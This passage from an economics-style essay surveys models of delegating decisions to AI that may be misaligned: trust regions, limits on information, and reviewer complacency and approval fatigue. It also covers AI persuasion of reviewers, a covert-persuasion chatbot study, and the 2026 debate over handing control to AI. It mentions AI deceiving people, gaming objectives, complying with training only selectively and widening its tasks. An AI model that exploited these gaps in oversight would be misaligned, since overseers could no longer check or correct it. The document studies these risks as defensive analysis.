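In the 2026 version of *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang let the official fix the share of each group that receives the treatment, while the AI chooses which people receive it. If she sets the share at 40%, the best case is still a gain of 0.4, but the worst case improves from a loss of 0.6 to a loss of 0.4. A lower share reduces the possible gain and loss equally.

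To get better terms than that, she also has to restrict the AI's information. Suppose the information she gives it can't identify any group of patients in which fewer than a third would benefit. The most revealing information of this kind identifies a tenth of patients as certain to benefit and leaves the rest with a one-in-three chance. She therefore has the AI treat a tenth of patients. If it is aligned, it can treat those who are certain to benefit, and she gains 0.1. If it is misaligned, the worst it can do is treat patients with a one-in-three chance, and she loses 0.033.

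| What the official allows | Best case | Worst case | Weight on the worst case below which the AI is worth using |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reports, she treats whom the report favours | 0.40 | −0.60 | 40% |
| AI treats 40%, using any information | 0.40 | −0.40 | 50% |
| AI treats 25%, and can't identify patients with less than a 20% chance of benefit | 0.25 | −0.15 | 62.5% |
| AI treats 10%, and can't identify patients with less than a one-in-three chance | 0.10 | −0.03 | 75% |

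She should tighten both limits as she gives the worst case more weight, and stop using the AI if that weight exceeds about 83%.

The best restrictions hide only one side of the evidence from the AI. When a treatment usually fails, the official should let the AI see information that identifies people the treatment would certainly help, but not information that identifies people the treatment would certainly harm, because a misaligned AI could use that to choose whom to harm. When a treatment usually works, she should let the AI see the second kind of information but not the first, because its task is then to find the few people she shouldn't treat.

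The AI is most useful where the official is least sure what to do. In an example with three age groups, the treatment helps 44% of people aged 18 to 39, 70% of those aged 40 to 75 and 10% of those over 75. As she gives the worst case more weight, she should stop using the AI first for the oldest group, at a weight of about 56%, then for the middle group, at 71%, and last for the youngest, whose success rate is closest to one half, at 90%.

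### Trusting only moderate advice

In *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026), a human makes the decision and the AI only gives advice. With a known probability, the AI is aligned and reports honestly. Otherwise it may report anything, and the human prepares for the report that would harm her most. She also has her own evidence, which the AI doesn't see.

Dworczak and Smolin prove that her best rule is to set a "trust region", a range of beliefs she will accept from the AI. If its report falls inside the region, she takes it at face value and combines it with her own evidence. If the report is more extreme, she treats it as if it lay on the edge of the region.

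Their main example is a doctor deciding whether a patient needs further tests. An AI reads the X-ray and reports the probability that the patient is ill. Illness and health are equally likely beforehand, and the right decision is equally valuable in both cases. The doctor's own evidence and the X-ray are each equally likely to point to any probability from 0 to 1. If the AI is aligned with probability α, and α is above one half, the lower end of the trust region is

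[√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)]/(2α),

and the upper end is 1 minus this number.

| Chance that the AI is aligned | Reports the doctor takes at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None |
| 60% | 45% to 55% |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

If the AI is 90% likely to be aligned and reports a 99% chance of illness, the doctor treats it as a report of 76%. She orders tests only if the chance of illness is at least 24% based on her own evidence. The AI's report alone can't make her order them, no matter how certain it claims to be.

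The next table shows how often the doctor decides correctly when the AI is 90% likely to be aligned. The last column is the average success rate she can guarantee before she knows which kind of AI she has.

| What the doctor does with the report | Correct if the AI is aligned | Correct if it is as harmful as possible | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Always believes it | 83.3% | 25.0% | 77.5% |
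| Uses the trust region | 82.4% | 55.1% | 79.7% |

With the trust region, she does less than one percentage point worse if the AI is honest and 30 points better if it isn't. If missing an illness were worse than ordering needless tests, the region would shift upwards, and she would be more sceptical of reassuring reports.

The doctor doesn't have to commit to this rule, because following it is also her best response to each report if a misaligned AI would lie in the most damaging way. Dworczak and Smolin still recommend writing the rule down in advance, so that people don't decide case by case how much to trust the system.

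The probability of alignment that makes an AI worth consulting depends on the decision. If there are two possible states, such as ill and healthy, the probability must exceed one half. With N possible states, the threshold lies between 1/N and one half, depending on what the AI knows. Suppose a machine has one of ten equally likely faults, and the AI knows which. An engineer who checks one fault at random will be right 10% of the time. If the AI is 20% likely to be aligned and she checks the fault it names, she will be right at least 20% of the time, even if a misaligned AI always names the wrong fault.

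The threshold is higher when the decision-maker has only two actions and no evidence of her own. Let G be her average gain from taking the second action whenever it is better than the first, and L the average loss she would suffer by taking it whenever it is worse. The threshold is then

max(L, G)/(L + G),

which is never below one half. Above it she should follow every recommendation, and below it none. If an AI knows exactly whom the official's treatment would help, G is 0.4 and L is 0.6. She should follow its advice only if it is more than 60% likely to be aligned, which matches the 40% limit on the weight of the worst case in Fudenberg and Liang's first example.

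### How the three models differ

| | Herrmann and colleagues | Fudenberg and Liang (2026) | Dworczak and Smolin |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI knows | Possibly more than the principal, possibly less | Exactly how the information it receives predicts success | Evidence that adds to the principal's own |
| What the AI wants | Anything, with probabilities that she can estimate | What she wants, or the exact opposite | To report honestly, with a known probability; otherwise anything |
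| What she can restrict | Which kinds of decision it makes | How many people it treats and what it sees | How far its advice can move her |

Herrmann and colleagues require the most information from the principal, who must assign probabilities to the AI's beliefs, its values and the problems it will meet. Dworczak and Smolin's decision-maker needs to know the probability that the AI is aligned and have a good idea of the quality of its evidence. Fudenberg and Liang's official needs only the success rate in each group, the limits and a weight for the worst case.

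The official should give the worst case more weight than the chance that the AI is misaligned, because the best case also assumes that the information turns out to be as useful as the limits allow. If the information were useless, even an aligned AI treating a tenth of people could do no better than choose them at random, and the official would lose 0.02.

### Are worst-case models too pessimistic?

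Fudenberg and Liang model a misaligned AI that does as much damage as it can, and Dworczak and Smolin guard against the same kind of AI. This is a harsher assumption than in worst-case models of human agents, where the agent's own aims limit what he will do. A system trained on a slightly wrong measure of success would probably still do what people want in most cases.

Suppose the official's AI is 55% likely to be aligned. If it is misaligned, it still recommends treatment for everyone who would benefit, but also for another 10% of the population who wouldn't. Following its advice is worth 0.4 if it is aligned and 0.3 if it isn't. Yet under Dworczak and Smolin's rule, the official ignores the advice and gets 0, because 55% is below the 60% threshold.

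Fudenberg and Liang cite cases of AI systems deceiving people, gaming their objectives or complying with their training only selectively. These cases show that an AI can pursue other aims, but not that it would try to do as much harm as possible. The better reason to plan for the worst case is that nobody can list all the ways an AI might go wrong, and a worst-case guarantee covers all of them. A principal can lose little by insisting on such a guarantee, as in the doctor example, but loses a lot when the choice is all or nothing. A principal with good evidence that any misalignment would be mild should then use that evidence. Fudenberg and Liang leave partly aligned systems to future work.

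### Are they too optimistic about enforcement?

The same models assume that the limits on the AI work. Dworczak and Smolin's guarantee requires a human to keep final authority, which may be hard if the AI is persuasive. In Herrmann and colleagues' model, the principal can restrict the AI to one kind of decision, but an AI with greater reach may widen a narrow task.

Fudenberg and Liang's limit on information is especially hard to verify. The official has to know how much the AI can learn from the data she gives it, although she uses the AI because it finds patterns she can't. If she removes a sensitive attribute, the AI may still infer it from medical images or clinical notes. Fudenberg and Liang assume she can set the limit freely and leave open how to derive it from real data.

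Suppose the official believes that the AI can't identify patients with less than a one-in-three chance of benefiting, when in fact it can find people whom the treatment is certain to harm. If she has it treat a tenth of the population, her worst-case loss is 0.1 instead of 0.033. The loss can't exceed 0.1 because she can still count how many people receive the treatment. Regulators already make similar checks on employers and lenders, whose hiring and approval rates are easier to observe than whether each decision was right. If the official doubts her control over what the AI can infer, she should lower the number of people it may treat.

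## If people keep the final say over an AI, do they keep control?

Laws and companies often require a person to approve what an AI proposes. Suppose the owner's AI drafts an order for a new plant, which takes effect only when she signs it. She has formal authority over every order, but real authority only over those she knows enough about to reject. If she signs the rest without reading them, the AI in effect decides them.

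Her control therefore depends on how often and how well she checks. If she reads half of the orders and recognises half of the bad ones she reads, three quarters of the bad orders go through.

### Why a good AI can make people careless

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to a firm with an employee and an AI. The AI does the research that the boss did in the original model. It costs nothing to run, has the same aims as the boss and succeeds with a known probability E. The rest of the model is unchanged, so whoever has the right to decide follows the other's recommendation only if their own research has failed.

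In the earlier example of the search for a plant site, the owner's favourite site is worth 1 to her and 0.5 to the manager, while his favourite is worth 1 to him and 0.9 to her. The effort needed to learn about the sites with probability e lowers his payoff by 0.625e².

If the manager decides, his research gains him 1 when the AI has failed. When the AI has succeeded, it gains him only 0.5, because he could have built on the owner's favourite site without doing any research. He therefore chooses

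e = 0.8(1 − 0.5E).

If the AI decides, his research matters only when the AI has failed, so he chooses e = 0.8(1 − E).

| Chance that the AI succeeds | Chance that the manager learns, if he decides | How often he follows the AI | Owner's payoff if he decides | Owner's payoff if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no AI) | 80% | 0% | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| 30% | 68% | 10% | 0.708 | 0.653 |
| 50% | 60% | 20% | 0.740 | 0.680 |
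| 70% | 52% | 34% | 0.804 | 0.765 |
| 90% | 44% | 50% | 0.900 | 0.907 |

The better the AI is, the less the manager does. Athey and colleagues describe the risk that he will "fall asleep at the wheel". He works harder when he has the final say, so the owner should let him decide unless the AI succeeds more than 87.5% of the time. (The working paper also gives a shortcut condition for costs of this kind, but it doesn't follow from the paper's own payoffs, which the table uses directly.)

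A mediocre AI can be worse than none. One that succeeds 30% of the time lowers the owner's payoff from 0.720 to 0.708, because she loses more from the manager's reduced effort than she gains from the AI's discoveries. The AI is worth having only if it succeeds more than 40% of the time when the manager decides, or more than 61% of the time when the AI decides.

The owner may also gain from an AI whose recommendations the manager dislikes, which Athey and colleagues call an antagonistic AI. Suppose the AI still succeeds 30% of the time, but recommends a site worth 0.9 to the owner and nothing to the manager. He can no longer rely on the AI for a tolerable site, so his chance of learning goes back up to 80%, and her payoff rises to 0.774.

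These results hold only when the person's aims are close to the owner's and the person's effort responds strongly to the AI. If the manager's favourite site were worth only 0.3 to the owner, she should always let the AI decide and would want it to be as reliable as possible.

### When better information makes decisions worse

Even a person who pays attention can misuse a good prediction. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm to score reports of child maltreatment. Reports that score high enough go forward automatically, and a social worker who sees the score decides about the rest. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) uses this example to study a principal who has a prediction and can either act on it or pass the decision to someone who has their own evidence and preferences.

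Suppose the head of the agency wants an investigation whenever a child is more likely than not to be in danger. The social worker finds investigations burdensome and wants one only if the risk is above 70%. His evidence is correct 80% of the time. If the algorithm's estimate of the risk is 60%, his evidence will change that to either 86% or 27%. In both cases he will do what she would want if she saw his evidence, so she should let him decide. He will be right 80% of the time, compared with 60% if she ordered an investigation herself.

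Xu proves that a principal facing a yes-or-no decision gains by delegating only if the agent's evidence could lead him to either answer and she would agree with him in both cases.

A better-informed worker can fail this test where a poorly informed one does no harm. Suppose the algorithm puts the risk at 80%.

| How often the worker's evidence is right | Risk after reassuring evidence | What he does | Correct decisions |
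|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | Always investigates | 80% |
| 70% | 63% | Follows his evidence | 70% |
| 90% | 31% | Follows his evidence | 90% |

In the middle row, the worker knows just enough to decide against investigations that the head of the agency would want. If she is free to decide, his extra knowledge can't hurt her, since she can order the investigation and be right 80% of the time. It does hurt her if the rules require that a human always decide. Xu reads Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act as such a rule, but the article requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, which need not mean that they make every decision.

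A better algorithm can also do harm. Suppose half of the reported children are in danger and the agency has no algorithm. The worker follows his own evidence, which is right 80% of the time. The agency then gives him an algorithm that is right 70% of the time. When the algorithm indicates danger, he still follows his own evidence. When it indicates safety, the risk is 30%. Alarming evidence of his own raises the risk to 63%, which is still too low for him to investigate, so he never investigates these cases. Overall, the agency is now right 75% of the time instead of 80%.

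The agency could fix this by never letting the algorithm report a risk below 37%, so that the worker would act on his own evidence again. It could also buy a much better algorithm. One that is right 90% of the time would raise the share of correct decisions to 90%, but only because the agency would no longer use the worker's evidence.

Xu suggests differing aims explain why people often do no better with algorithms than without them. In one medical study that Xu cites, an algorithm didn't help clinicians choose antidepressants more accurately, and with or without it, they did worse than the algorithm alone. The model fits this result, but the same result could occur if clinicians shared the algorithm's aims but misjudged how far to trust it.

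### Who draws up the options

A person who chooses freely from a list may have little control if the AI wrote the list. Suppose the right plant size is 0.5 and an AI's preferred size is 0.6. The AI can offer the owner only 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. If she picks 0.6, the closest to the right size, she builds the plant the AI preferred. This reverses the roles in constrained delegation, where the owner limits the options and the expert chooses among them.

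Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that an AI that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still sign off. The AI's vendor shapes those options in advance through training that customers can't undo. Park uses "behavioural feasible set" to mean the recommendations that customers can still get from the system.

To measure it, Park gave four language models 20 business dilemmas, each with a cautious option and a more profitable or convenient one. In one, a food producer finds rising contamination that is still within legal limits, and can either halt production or keep monitoring. Park asked each question 50 times in neutral terms, then 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure, such as looming bankruptcy. The table covers the dilemmas in which the model chose the cautious option at least half the time under the neutral wording.

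| Model | How often pressure turned the majority against caution |
|---|---|
| Llama, before its developer's final training | 67% |
| Llama, after that training | 9% |
| GPT | 25% |
| Claude | 2% |

A strong initial preference is hard to reverse. If a model picks its favoured option with probability p, Park's measure of the shift needed to reach an even split comes to

½ ln(1/(4p(1 − p))),

which is 0.51 when p is 90% and 1.61 when p is 99%. In the trained Llama model, pressure reversed two of the four dilemmas that needed the smallest shift and none of the nine that needed the largest.

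The training also changed which group the Llama models ranked first. When Park asked them to rank five groups with a stake in a decision, the untrained version put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8% of the time. After training, shareholders came first 28% of the time and customers 42%.

The experiment used small models from 2024 and 2025 and involved no managers, so it doesn't show how often people would follow the recommendations. Many people would also want an AI to resist trading safety for profit. A constant bias is fairly easy to allow for. An owner who knows her system almost always urges caution learns little when it does so again, but she can't allow for an option the system never mentions.

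### Do people read what they approve?

Much of the recent evidence comes from programmers, because their AI agents often ask for permission before each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

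The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic was also arguing for a feature that replaces these requests with an automated check. That check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 89.6%, so the human approval added almost nothing.

However, the automated check gives real authority to a second AI rather than returning control to people. The second AI is a good safeguard against the first one's mistakes, but a poor one if both have the same flaw.

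People do use their judgement when an agent asks about something larger. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupt it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They step in when they see something wrong instead of approving every action.

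This works only if they notice the problem in time. In the same study, people appeared to be involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. Just 0.8% of all actions appeared to be irreversible. An AI made these classifications, and it couldn't see any checks that customers made elsewhere.

Several companies now doubt that people can usefully approve every action an AI agent takes. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity and Anthropic call approval fatigue a core vulnerability, and Microsoft argues that only uncertain or high-impact actions should go to a human reviewer. The problem is older than AI agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes flight crews who followed automated recommendations they wouldn't have made themselves and cross-checked less when the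 automation was present.

It also lists remedies. Reviewers can be given enough time to think and asked to record their own judgement before they see the AI's, and to give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. The organisation can check a sample of their approvals. Recording a judgement first directly addresses the problem in Athey and colleagues' model, since reviewers can't rely on a recommendation they haven't seen. But *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks, so it is unclear how well such remedies work in ordinary workplaces.

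### Can an AI talk its reviewer round?

A reviewer who reads everything may still agree with a bad proposal if the AI argues well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change British participants' views on policy in text chats. The AI systems shifted opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had picked the issues and researched them in advance. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to a charity.

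The advantage seems to come from the amount of information the AI supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. An organisation could therefore reduce an AI's influence over reviewers by limiting how much it writes in support of a proposal.

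Persuasion is much weaker when the subject rarely comes up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. With some people, it covertly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever a conversation gave it a chance to. After eight weeks, this had moved support for a specific proposal by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points. The chatbot never mentioned the subject to four in ten people in the covert group.

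Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. Their result is less reassuring about human approval of an AI's decisions, because an AI that asks a person to approve a decision can always argue for it. The openly persuasive chatbot also moved supporters and opponents of a basic income in opposite directions, so it can't have brought both groups closer to the truth. In the theory of advice, the listener allows for the speaker's bias, but these participants don't seem to have allowed for it enough. Still, a manager who sees how her decisions turn out may learn to discount an AI's arguments in a way that people discussing politics do not.

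### The dispute of November 2026

Mills reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, November 25, 2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Supporters of this view argue that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing it control becomes irrational or even unethical. They point to driverless cars, which they say people should prefer once statistics show them to be safer.

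Critics told Axios that this is a slippery slope towards giving up free will. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball of OpenAI says many in the industry expect a handover without wanting one. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying people share "the intuition that it is inevitable".

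Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, even where another arrangement would be more efficient (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also complained that rivals repeat slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

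Not everyone accepted this answer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks. In February, for example, he had said of life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Axios stood by its report. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, is as critical of the other side, arguing that AI companies that reject a handover have no better plan and that the only real alternative is not to build superintelligent AI.

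### Which of these claims the theory bears on

In the theory, better performance alone doesn't justify giving an AI control. The principal also has to consider the AI's goals and what else it could do with the power. Driverless cars are an easy case because outsiders can count crashes and a regulator can withdraw a permit, as California did for freeways. Nobody has a comparable test of how well an AI would govern.

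Herrmann and colleagues' result supports Amodei's distinction, since they find that delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment, while delegating one kind of decision requires much less. But the two can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a finance minister lets an AI draft the budget, choose which alternatives she sees and write the case for each. She has delegated only a task and still signs the budget, yet the AI may have real authority over much of what the government does.

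For the same reason, a promise that people will stay in control means little without an explanation of how they will know when to say no. Amodei's complaint about slogans is fair to that extent. Mills reports Anthropic's assurance that it trains its AI not to undermine human oversight. The complaint applies equally to that assurance, because an AI can avoid undermining oversight while the people responsible for it approve everything.

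OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Athey and colleagues also find that a weaker AI can be better, but their reason is that people then work harder. The owner in their model would hand the decision to a perfect AI that shared her aims.

None of the models supports a handover that people could not reverse. They assume the principal can enforce any limits she sets, and in most of them she delegates a single decision. If she misjudges the agent, she loses on that decision and can choose differently next time. After a permanent handover, the same mistake would affect every later decision.

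The theory can't establish whether a handover is inevitable or how much self-determination is worth. If people value governing themselves, the principal's payoff should include that value, and an AI would have to make correspondingly better decisions before she should delegate to it. Amodei and Altman both say that efficiency or capability doesn't justify giving up control of society. That is a judgement about the value of self-determination, which a model of delegation couldn't prove.
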